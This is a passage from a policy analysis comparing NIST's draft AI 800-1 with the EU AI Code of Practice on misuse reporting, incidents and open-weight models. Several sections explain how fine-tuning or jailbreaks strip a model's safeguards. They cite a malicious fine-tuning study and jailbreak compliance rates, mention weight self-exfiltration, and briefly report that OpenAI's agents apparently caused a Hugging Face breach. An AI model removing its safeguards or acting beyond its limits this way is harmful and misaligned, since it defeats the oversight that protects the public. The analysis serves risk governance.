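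NIST gives more attention to people who speak up. It recommends policies that protect and reward anyone who reports a misuse-related problem, and a formal process for promptly deciding on concerns from employees, contractors and the public. It also suggests keeping an internal record of weaknesses in the company's risk management and errors in its disclosures. An auditor would find that record valuable, but the draft doesn't recommend having an auditor.

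### Reports for the public and for the regulator

NIST's main reporting tool is a public transparency report, which the developer updates regularly, for instance with each major version of a model. The developer publishes its test methods and results, its safeguards, relevant information about training data, how it makes release decisions and its plans for improving safety. The developer also explains what companies that build on the model should do to manage misuse. NIST would let the developer withhold details that would endanger the public or help people defeat the safeguards.

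A second NIST practice is to share more detailed information with other developers and companies in the supply chain. The developer would give them, as appropriate, at least the information described in the draft's documentation sections. It would also share its threat profiles so that others don't have to start from scratch, though NIST accepts that some profiles are too sensitive to share widely.

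The EU code sends most of its information to the AI Office. Besides the company framework, a signatory provides a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the test results and the case for accepting the risks, along with:

- how the company trained the model and what it intends the model to do, including the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user's first message);
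- the Security Goal and the controls that meet it;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, within the limits of confidentiality;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ from it;
- developments that materially change the wider risks, such as a training method that makes advanced models easier to build.

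The signatory can remove from the report only what national security laws require it to withhold. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risks.

A serious incident or access to new tools can give the signatory reason to update the report. If the reason is its own change to the model, the signatory must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version.

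The signatory also sends an update at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. The Code allows the signatory to skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the signatory's range within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk identified. Affordances include access to tools, so a model that gains a web browser or a new programming tool would no longer qualify for the first exception.

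The EU code calls for much less public reporting. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their protections. A signatory whose models are all similarly safe or safer doesn't need to publish a summary of its framework.

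### Should the public see the evidence?

A regulator can receive information that would be dangerous to publish. Attackers could use an account of how a model helped with a virus, or of which security controls protect its weights. A company would also be reluctant to publish its development plans for the next six months, since competitors would read them. EU confidentiality rules protect what signatories send to the AI Office, so signatories have less reason to withhold information.

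A regulator can also ask for information that a developer has left out. Suppose a company runs ten tests for biological misuse. Nine are reassuring, but one suggests that the model gives novices real help. A developer following NIST could withhold that result because publishing it might help attackers, and readers might never learn that the test took place. Under the EU code, the AI Office would receive all ten results. If something looks wrong, the Commission can use its enforcement powers, which include requests for information, access to models and recalls, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

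But the public then has to trust the AI Office. Its staff may misunderstand a test or be slow to object, and outsiders can't correct a mistake in a report they have never seen. Confidential reports also do little to help a hospital or bank that uses the model, or a rival developer that could learn from the company's methods. NIST argues similarly in its cyber appendix that companies are still working out how to estimate the effects of cyber misuse, and that openness lets security specialists challenge their assumptions. Where a full analysis is too sensitive to publish, NIST suggests publishing the method, the data sources or the open questions.

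That compromise would suit the EU code well. The AI Office needs the full evidence to check a particular release, while outside experts can often criticise a method without seeing the dangerous results. The code permits such publication, but its test for when publication is necessary is vague. A company could argue that a public summary is never necessary because the AI Office already has the whole report. But outside criticism nearly always helps to assess a risk, so one could also argue that some publication is nearly always necessary. The second reading gives the measure more purpose, but signatories are the first to judge what is necessary.

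Outside evaluators can also inform the public. Under the EU code, they keep control over publishing their own findings, within the limits of confidentiality, so they could still publish if a signatory decided not to release a summary.

### Incident reports

The EU code sets a deadline for a first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, according to the harm that a model has directly or indirectly caused:

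- **Two days:** a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights.
- **Ten days:** a person's death.
- **Fifteen days:** serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

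The time runs from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so the five days would have ended on 25 July if the code applied to models in testing. The code allows late reports only in exceptional circumstances.

One event can trigger several reporting deadlines. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the company has five days to report the attack and ten to report the death. If the attack also irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report the disruption. It may not know that soon whether the damage is irreversible, so a cautious company would report early and correct the details later. The code makes this easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

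The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company lacks some of this information, it can say so. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of the resolution, the company sends a final report that includes a root cause analysis.

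If the reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company could benefit from not looking for incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice reduces that incentive by requiring signatories to search for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

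Under the NIST draft, the developer decides which kinds of misuse to report. It collects verified reports in a standard format and shares them with relevant third parties, such as incident databases and other developers. NIST sets no deadline and doesn't name a public authority as the recipient, although it recommends working with law enforcement to track misuse.

The emphasis on verified reports makes a shared database more reliable, but verification takes time. While an attack is still spreading, an early warning based on suspicion is more useful. The EU deadlines are better for early warning, as long as the AI Office can act on the reports it receives.

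NIST has the better list of recipients for incident reports because it includes other developers. A technique that gets past one company's safeguards may work on a competitor's model the same day, and the competitor can fix the weakness faster than a regulator can. The EU code has no general duty to warn other developers.

The NIST draft can also cover failed attempts at misuse. A developer could choose to report that it had blocked a group seeking help with a chemical weapon, even though nobody was harmed. Under the EU code, this would normally be a near miss. It might require an update to the Model Report, but it wouldn't start any of the four deadlines. NIST also suggests drills for urgent cases of misuse, which could show whether a company can gather the facts in a few days.

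### Researchers and bounties

Both documents protect outsiders who look for faults in a model, but the EU code's promise not to retaliate covers only independent external evaluators. These evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, use their access for dangerous activities or threaten anyone with their findings, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. Where available, their access includes the model's chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before an answer.

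The NIST draft's safe harbour covers any external safety researcher who acts in good faith and follows the company's disclosure procedure, and it includes a promise not to restrict the researcher's account. This would help someone with an ordinary paid account who discovers a way around the safeguards without having applied to be an evaluator. The EU conditions are more precise about what researchers may do, but this person might not benefit from them.

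NIST recommends a bounty programme, with published terms and a clear submission process, that rewards researchers for finding model flaws, including weak safeguards. The EU code mentions bug bounties as one possible way to monitor a model after release. Its security appendix also lists them, where appropriate, as a control for a signatory's public-facing systems. A signatory could therefore pay people to find security flaws in its website but offer nothing for a new method of extracting weapons advice from the model.

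### Companies in the supply chain

A developer often depends on other companies to protect and distribute its model. Under the NIST draft, a cloud provider can secure the model weights on its machines and discuss with the developer how much protection a particular model needs. A platform that hosts models or training datasets can prohibit misuse in its terms of service, monitor for violations and report the evidence. A platform that hosts only model output, such as images or text, can share information about misuse.

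NIST's biological appendix extends this cooperation to companies outside the AI industry. A developer could work with firms that make DNA to order, because someone who uses a model to design a dangerous sequence may still need such a firm to produce it. The model could attach a digitally signed certificate to each sequence it designs, recording where the design came from and what the user intended. The DNA company could check the certificate before filling the order. Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could also watch for suspicious patterns.

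The EU code covers only providers of models with systemic risk. In its recitals, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and companies that modify or build on their models. One of its optional safety measures is to offer tools that help others reduce the risks. But a signatory that keeps its weights on a cloud company's machines is still responsible for meeting its Security Goal, so it would presumably need a contract requiring the cloud company to help.

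This gives the EU code more force over the developer and the NIST draft more practical advice for everyone else.

### The cost to smaller developers

Many of these duties cost about the same whatever the company's size. If security and reporting need ten full-time employees, that is 10% of the staff at a company of 100 people and 0.2% at a company of 5,000. Large developers may also already have auditors, risk officers and security teams. Small developers could reasonably fear that the rules would protect their biggest competitors.

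NIST accepts that practice may vary with a developer's size and resources. It also suggests cheaper methods, such as scanning automatically for misuse and having people review only the suspicious cases.

The EU code makes concessions for small and medium-sized companies and for small mid-caps, the next size up. They may put less detail in their Model Reports where their size makes this necessary. One board member can oversee systemic risk instead of a committee, and the board itself can periodically assess the company's work instead of appointing an auditor. The AI Office may also help them find or support outside evaluators.

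However, the commitments on security and incident reporting make no specific concession to small companies. A small signatory has to defend its weights against the same ten professional attackers as a large one, and report a serious cyberattack within the same five days. This is harsh on the company but right for the public, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whether it came from a start-up or from Google.

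Few small developers can afford to train a model that passes the AI Act's threshold. If the threshold soon covers many more models, as the code's chairs warned, more small companies will face the full cost. Some companies outside Europe might also be affected. CSET suggested that the chapter, as a minimum standard, could indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

Basing concessions on a model's danger would be fairer than basing them on the size of its developer's workforce. The code already does this when it exempts a model from security duties because it is weaker than one that anyone can download. A small company with a very capable model needs help more than it needs an exemption. The code offers such companies support from the AI Office for outside evaluation, but not for security.

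## How each document treats open-weight models

Most of the protections described so far work only while the developer keeps the model on its own machines. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a rented server, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply.

Refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. This takes far less computing power than the original training. A classifier that screens questions and answers is usually a separate program, so the user can leave it out.

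The developer also can't see what people ask the model, so it may learn of misuse only from the police or the press. It can't recall the model either. Suppose testers discover two months after release that a model gives real help with making a nerve agent. A company that sells access can switch the model off the same day, but if it has published the weights, deleting the download page won't disable the copies people already have.

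Openness also has benefits. Researchers can study the model without asking permission, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. Neither document bans open release, but it fits poorly into the processes they describe, which are designed for a developer that controls its model.

### The first NIST draft and its critics

In its first draft, of July 2024, NIST advised developers to increase access to a model only when they had adequately managed the misuse risks. Its two examples of increasing access were releasing the weights and offering the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. At a minimum, the risk had to be within the developer's own tolerance. If it wasn't, the developer was to decide whether to modify, delay or cancel the release.

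The draft also warned that sharing weights can greatly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. It suggested that developers look for other ways to spot patterns of malicious behaviour when people can run a model independently. A developer that could no longer reduce access could still use what it learned when deciding on its next model.

SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies in software and information, objected in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that these recommendations would be extremely difficult for any developer to follow and "even harder (if not impossible)" for developers of open models, who have less control over how people use them. SIIA also expected readers to take "managing" a risk to mean reducing the possibility of harm to zero.

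That last point is weak, because the draft let each developer set its own risk tolerance. SIIA's better argument was that legislators had begun to write NIST guidance into law, and it gave Colorado's AI law as an example. An open developer could sensibly ignore a recommendation in a voluntary guideline, but the same recommendation would become a serious problem if a state made it compulsory.

SIIA asked for a marginal-risk approach, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, had already recommended for open models. It also pointed out that openness comes in degrees. A developer might offer only a hosted model, let customers fine-tune it through an API, publish the weights under a restrictive licence, or publish the training data as well. A single rule for "open models" would treat these very different releases alike. Because other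 companies adapt and deploy open models, SIIA wanted guidance for those companies too, instead of expectations only for the first developer.

### What NIST changed

The second draft adopted much of this:

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Compare the model's impact with that of other available tools | Apply the whole document only to the risk the model adds |
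| Decision to release | Increase access only when risks are adequately managed | Base the decision on the available safeguards and how well they work |
| Risk still too high | Determine whether to modify, delay or cancel | Determine whether to modify or delay |
| Warning about published weights | In the main text and an appendix | In an appendix |
| Copies outside the developer's control | Consider other ways to detect malicious patterns | Keep a channel for reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms |
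| Staged release | Expand the audience gradually | Expand the audience gradually, and consider an API before publishing weights |
| No adequate safeguard exists | Change the plan or don't develop the model | Change the plan, including by delaying development |

The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of the recommendations the coalition submitted in September 2024. Many others also commented, so it is hard to say whose arguments persuaded NIST.

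The new advice on APIs and hosting platforms makes the second draft more useful to developers who intend to publish weights. The first draft mainly described what they would lose by doing so. But the second draft is less helpful for deciding whether to release, because it no longer mentions cancellation. Delay helps when a developer needs a few more weeks to repair a filter, but it helps much less when users can remove every known safeguard, because the same problem will exist after the delay. The obvious alternative then is to cancel the open release and perhaps sell access instead, which a developer could still treat as a modified release under the second draft.

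NIST responded differently to SIIA's request that the guidelines label a practice "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed for it. The first draft had used that word for all seven objectives. The second called them "target" outcomes and put the caution about what science can achieve in a footnote.

### Following the second draft's advice

A developer that wants to publish a model with a good knowledge of chemistry starts with marginal risk, the risk that publication would add, and has to choose the right baseline for measuring it. The closest comparison is with models that the attacker can already download and with closed models as they perform behind their safeguards. If the developer compares its model with a rival's closed model without its safeguards, it will underestimate the added risk.

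The developer then tests the model at each level of access an attacker might have, as NIST recommends. For an open release, the red team needs the weights and permission to fine-tune them. If the team can't misuse the model through an ordinary API but can after two days of fine-tuning, the developer could reasonably sell access without fine-tuning, yet conclude that publishing the weights would be dangerous.

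NIST lists two protections that are harder to remove than refusals. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or use training methods designed to make later fine-tuning less effective. But NIST's biological appendix warns that a model may work out the missing material from related subjects, and that someone who steals the weights could train the model on the excluded data. Anyone who downloads open weights could do the same. A developer that relies on filtered data should therefore test how much of the missing knowledge a competent attacker could restore.

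NIST suggests offering a model through an API before releasing its weights. The developer can then see what people want from the model, how often they try to misuse it and whether it is more capable than tests showed. If something goes wrong, the developer can still withdraw it. A few months of API access would give better evidence about ordinary use than most laboratory tests. It would give less evidence about what happens after the weights are released, because API customers can't make all the changes that someone with the weights could, and a patient attacker might wait for the release.

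After publishing a model's weights, the developer depends on others to help limit misuse. NIST recommends that developers give people a way to report misuse and work with hosting platforms against versions that are "intended to increase misuse". For example, a platform could remove a copy that someone had retrained to write ransomware and advertised for that purpose. Removal would make the copy harder for casual misusers to find, but would do little against a group that already has the file or can exchange it privately.

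### What the EU rules require

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties. Under Article 53, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. Under Article 54, those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Neither exemption covers models with systemic risk, so their providers must meet all the duties under Article 55 whether or not they publish the weights.

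The EU code covers open models under its general rules rather than in a separate chapter. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and take account of how the company will release the model. Samwald and colleagues give fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) as examples of that pressure. A company that publishes weights has to assume that people will retrain the model, while one that sells access and doesn't allow fine-tuning can concentrate on jailbreaks.

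The more a release depends on safeguards to keep risks acceptable, the more robust those safeguards must be. If a model's risks would be acceptable even with every refusal removed, the company can justify the release without safeguards that survive fine-tuning. If the risks are acceptable only because the model refuses harmful requests, the company needs to show that fine-tuning won't remove those refusals. NIST describes existing safeguards as often "brittle", so few companies could show this today for a very capable model. The case for an open release will therefore usually rest on what the model can do without its safeguards.

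The code's safety margin also matters more for open-weight models, because people outside the company can improve them after the assessment using methods that nobody has invented yet. Recalling a model under Measure 4.2 would have little practical effect once its weights were public. The measure's requirement to act when risks will foreseeably become unacceptable soon is more useful, because before publication the company can still decide not to release the weights.

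The code lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as one example of how to stage access, which is close to NIST's advice to start with an API. Other provisions suit open models fairly well. Signatories can look for misuse in software repositories, known malware and public forums without seeing users' conversations. They can also give outside evaluators access by publishing the weights, but if they kept the version with the fewest safeguards private, they would still need to provide it to evaluators.

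### When the security commitment ends

The strictest duties in the EU code, the controls against theft, stop applying to a model once the public can download its weights, because nobody then needs to steal them. Until then, a company planning an open release has to guard the weights like any other signatory, which prevents the model from being stolen before the company has finished testing it.

A second provision affects closed models by exempting a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. One company's open release can therefore end another company's duty to protect the weights of a less capable model.

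This could happen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If a company released the world's best closed model on 1 June, an open model would match it around the beginning of October. A closed model that was already behind the best would have less time:

| Closed model's position at release | Time until an open model matches it |
|---|---|
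| Level with the best closed model | About 4 months |
| 1 month behind | About 3 months |
| 3 months behind | About 1 month |
| 4 months behind or more | Already matched |

The time in the second column is four months minus the model's distance from the front. The commitment would last slightly longer than this, because a model that equals an open one is not inferior to it. The commitment also covers the period before release. If the company in the first row had finished training in March, it would have to protect the weights from March to October, not just from June. Four months is an estimate for the field as a whole, so the gap for a particular model could be much shorter or longer.

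The code doesn't define "inferior". If models are compared by their overall scores on a general index, a closed model could lose its protection because it lags in mathematics and writing, even if it is the best in the world at virology. A thief who wanted help with a pathogen would then gain something that no open model offers.

The exemption could instead require the closed model to be worse than an open-weight model at everything. This would keep a dangerous closed model protected, but the exemption would hardly ever apply, since almost any model is better than its rivals at some obscure task. A slight advantage at one such task would be enough to require the company to keep securing the model's weights.

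The most sensible reading lies between these. The commitment is meant to keep the risks from theft acceptable, and under the recitals, signatories should interpret the code according to its purpose. A model should therefore count as inferior only if an open model is better at every capability that matters to its systemic risks, including hacking and weapons development. General knowledge and style would matter only where they contribute to a risk such as manipulation.

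The glossary defines "model" for this exemption as a single version, so a company couldn't combine one open model's skill at hacking with another's skill at biology and claim that together they beat its own. For the comparison, the company should use the version of its model that a thief would find most useful, which is the one with the fewest safeguards. Testers should give both models the same tools and put similar effort into elicitation. Otherwise the company could make its own model look inferior by testing it badly.

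The security commitment should still apply when a company's model is nearly tied with an open-weight model. The code requires a wide safety margin when a company claims under Appendix 2 that one model is as safe as another, but not when it claims that its model is inferior to an open-weight one. This is odd, because a mistake would be at least as serious. A company that wrongly concluded that its model was inferior could drop its defences and have the weights stolen, which can't be undone.

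The exemption gives leading companies less relief than these dates suggest because it applies model by model. A leading company will usually be training a better model on the same machines, and it still needs guards, encryption and staff checks for that model. The exemption would help a company with one ageing product much more than it would help a laboratory that releases models regularly. The testing and reporting commitments also still apply, and Article 55 of the AI Act still requires adequate cybersecurity from every provider in the class.

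The code's exemption applies to publicly available weights, regardless of who released them. If thieves stole a leading model and posted it online, the security commitment for that model would end, and every weaker model could become exempt too. This follows from the logic of the rule, since attackers would already have the better model, but it makes each company's security commitment depend partly on how carefully its competitors protect their models.

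### People who modify open models

Anyone can fine-tune an open model and publish the result, so the EU needs a rule for when that person becomes responsible for it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the modifier doesn't know how much computing power was used to train it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

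This limit is very high. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier would have to use more than 10^25 to exceed it, which is enough to put a new model in the systemic-risk class. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently exceed the limit.

A low computing-power threshold would have covered thousands of students and small companies that adapt models to a language or a trade, and it would have required them to produce safety assessments for changes that did not affect the risk. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. A small training run that removes a model's refusals may be more dangerous than a large one that teaches it Portuguese. Someone who removes refusals with a small run has none of the duties of a model provider under the AI Act,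 though other laws may apply.

The original provider is then mainly responsible and must foresee such changes under Measure 5.1. This is reasonable because the original provider knows more about the model, and the people who strip out safeguards are often anonymous. The arrangement works only if the original provider is in the systemic-risk class.

NIST sets no threshold. It advises companies that adapt a model to start from the developer's information and, if necessary, review all seven objectives, paying particular attention to safeguards and monitoring. A small firm that retrains an open model therefore gets more guidance from NIST's voluntary draft than from the EU code, which isn't addressed to such firms.

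### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, it tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described the method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous subjects. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises in an environment where it could write and run code. They then compared the retrained model with other open and closed models.

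It performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in its framework for both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase publicly available biological capabilities, but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study follows NIST's advice closely. The testers had the access an attacker would have and tried hard to elicit the model's capabilities. The comparison with o3 shows that the model was below a level of danger OpenAI had set in advance, which resembles the EU code's use of tiers. It provides little evidence about marginal risk, because o3 was available only behind OpenAI's safeguards. The comparison with other open models shows what risk publishing the model would add.

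OpenAI did not follow the suggestion to begin with an API, so it had no record of customers using this model before the release became irreversible. Its attack was also limited to the methods of mid-2025, and better training methods or new tools could raise the model's performance above what the researchers measured. This is less worrying just after release than in later years, because OpenAI had the staff and equipment to make a strong attempt.

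The EU's duties began to apply to new models three days before the release, but gpt-oss-120b probably fell outside the systemic-risk class. OpenAI reported that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. One of these chips can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Even at full speed throughout, the total would be:

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations = about 7.6 × 10^24 operations

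This is below 10^25, and real training runs use well under the hardware's full speed. The figure isn't conclusive, because the Commission's guidelines also count some computation outside the main run, such as that used to generate training data. But on this evidence, gpt-oss-120b would not be presumed to pose a systemic risk under the Act. OpenAI carried out one of the most relevant tests of an open model with no apparent duty to do so under Article 55.

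If the duties had applied, the study would have been a good part of an assessment, but a signatory also needs evidence on harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as its own independent evaluators.

### Chinese, American and French releases

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was among the strongest open models of its time. DeepSeek reported that the model used 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was:

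6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's model was trained with a third of the computing power set as the European threshold. Its technical report gave scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but no tests of whether the model could help with weapons. The NIST draft would have recommended such tests if the model met the American definition, which has no threshold for computing power. Under the AI Act, the extra duties would apply to a model like this only if the Commission designated it.

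Open weights allowed others to examine DeepSeek's later models without the company's cooperation. CAISI, the NIST centre responsible for the drafts, ran several on its own servers. It reported in September 2025 that the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. This is an advantage of openness, but the results came after the weights were public, too late to stop the release.

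Newer models have to go through the same steps. Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and the French company Mistral has announced that it will release the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 27 October 2026. The Act's rules on the threshold, rebuttal and designation are the same for open and closed models, so the models' licences don't affect their classification.

If Muse Glimmer is in the class, Meta must assess what people can do with the weights after removing the safeguards, whether or not it uses the code to show compliance. If Mistral Large 4 is in the class, a signatory in Mistral's position would have to protect the weights until it published them. Before publication, it would also have to decide whether the risks would remain acceptable once anyone could retrain the model, and assessing only the version behind an API would not be enough.

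### Too lax or too strict?

The NIST draft arguably lets a developer make an irreversible mistake without violating any of its recommendations. A company could publish a model that no safeguard can protect, record that the danger was within its tolerance and claim to have followed the guidelines. If it measured only each release's marginal risk, small increases could also add up, and the company couldn't withdraw older open models to reverse them.

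Open developers also object that NIST's "API first" advice is hard for groups with few resources to follow. A university group may be able to publish model weights but not to run a service for thousands of users or monitor use in any depth, so it might have to find a commercial partner or not release the model. The draft reduces this problem by varying its advice with a developer's resources, but, as SIIA warned, a legislature that copied the recommendations might leave out that flexibility. This is a better argument for careful legislation than for NIST to avoid saying that some weights should stay private.

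The EU code looks too lax mainly because too many developers fall outside it. DeepSeek-V3 was under the threshold and gpt-oss-120b probably was, although both were capable enough to be worth testing for misuse. As training becomes more efficient, the same amount of computing power will produce a more capable model, so more open models could be dangerous without being presumed to pose a systemic risk. The rule on modifiers also excludes nearly everyone who removes a model's safeguards. The Commission can designate a model, but if it does so after publication, it has missed the best time to act.

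The code may be too strict for the models it does cover. If no known safeguard survives determined fine-tuning, a provider whose model would be unacceptably dangerous without safeguards can't publish the weights. Critics could fairly call this a ban on the most capable open models, written as a robustness requirement. Supporters could reply that the lack of technology to make a dangerous model safe doesn't justify releasing it, and they are right about models more dangerous than anything already available.

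The harder case is a model weaker than one already available for download. The code no longer requires its developer to protect the weights from theft, which would add little danger. Yet the developer could still find that its model exceeds a risk tier and that it may not publish the weights. It would be more consistent to let the developer argue in its Model Report that publication would add equally little danger, provided it has fine-tuned both models and compared them on every dangerous capability.

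## What happened to each document after publication

By late November 2026, NIST had announced neither a final version of AI 800-1 nor its withdrawal. Within 22 days of the EU code's publication, the Commission confirmed it as a way to show compliance, and most of the leading American developers have signed it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers that breach the legal duties the code covers.

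### The NIST draft after January 2025

Five days after the second draft appeared, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had instructed NIST to write the guidelines. NIST continued the consultation anyway, updating the draft's web page on 4 February 2025 and taking comments until 15 March, 54 days after the rescission.

In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of digital policy, listed no step after the close of comments on the second draft. Going by its dates, comments on the first draft closed on 9 September 2024, and NIST produced a much longer second draft only 128 days later. By 24 November 2026, NIST had held the second set of comments for more than 20 months. A change of priorities explains this delay better than slow drafting does.

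One secondary source, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), suggests that work on the draft continued. A March 2026 update to it calls the draft "still an active and current initiative as of August 14, 2025". That date probably comes from a NIST concept paper published that day on security overlays, sets of security controls selected for a particular use of AI. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported that NIST planned to build the overlays from several of its documents, including "Draft NIST AI 800-1". NIST staff evidently still found the draft useful five months after comments closed, but that doesn't mean anyone was finishing it. In March 2026 the draft's page still had an invitation to comment by a deadline that had passed a year earlier. In late November, the second draft was still the latest version of AI 800-1 in NIST's news list for the center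 responsible for it.

On 24 November 2026 the center requested comments on a new draft on a related subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

The new draft, SP 2400-801, could take over AI 800-1's advice on uplift studies, but its subject is too narrow to replace all seven of AI 800-1's objectives. NIST also calls it an initial public draft, not a third draft of AI 800-1. Its number does make it look like a replacement. An earlier NIST document is numbered AI 100-2 E2025, and NIST now lists a draft numbered SP 2400-102 E2026. If NIST is converting its old numbers this way, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801.

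### A new name and new priorities

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes a statement in which the department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". AI 800-1 was voluntary and had never limited anyone, but this position probably made the renamed center less willing to finish it.

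The new mandate still allowed for this work. SSTI reported that the Commerce Department's first task for CAISI was to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and its second was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. CAISI would also be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI.

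The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It directed CAISI to work with leading American developers and gave NIST a part in preparing for AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's recommendation that the government build AI into existing incident-response doctrine.

The center's name changed again in autumn 2026, from CAISI to CAISSI, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list overlaps with the NIST draft's main examples but omits abusive sexual images. The center is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation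 of American technologies by foreign governments", which is how some in Washington would describe the EU code.

### Testing agreements and evaluations

CAISI put much of its effort into testing models itself. The institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit its new directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

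Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. Experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. A developer following the NIST draft tests its own model and chooses who sees the results, so a badly designed test might go unnoticed. Government evaluators solve this problem by running their own tests, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons that a company may not have.

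The agreements set no public standard for what happens after a test. NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements". If a test found that a model gave serious help with a chemical weapon, the company could presumably still release it, and outsiders might never learn the result. The NIST draft at least advises a developer in that position to decide whether to modify or delay the release.

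CAISI also continued to assess Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. These assessments are useful to American companies deciding whether to adopt the models, but have less to do with guiding American developers, the main audience for AI 800-1.

### Later guidance on measurement

In early 2026, the center also published three more technical documents in the AI 800 subseries, which NIST had created for the AI Safety Institute.

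AI 800-2 is a draft on automated benchmarks. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that it covers choosing what to measure, then running the tests and reporting the results. The draft warns that benchmarks work badly for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people.

AI 800-3 deals with the statistics. Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that it separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, an estimate of its performance on similar questions in general. A developer that wants to know how a model will perform for real users needs generalized accuracy, which is less certain than benchmark accuracy.

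A chemistry benchmark called DualChem can illustrate the difference. The center developed it with the company Scale AI, which released it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, and the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. If the questions were a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error of that score would be:

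√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) = about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

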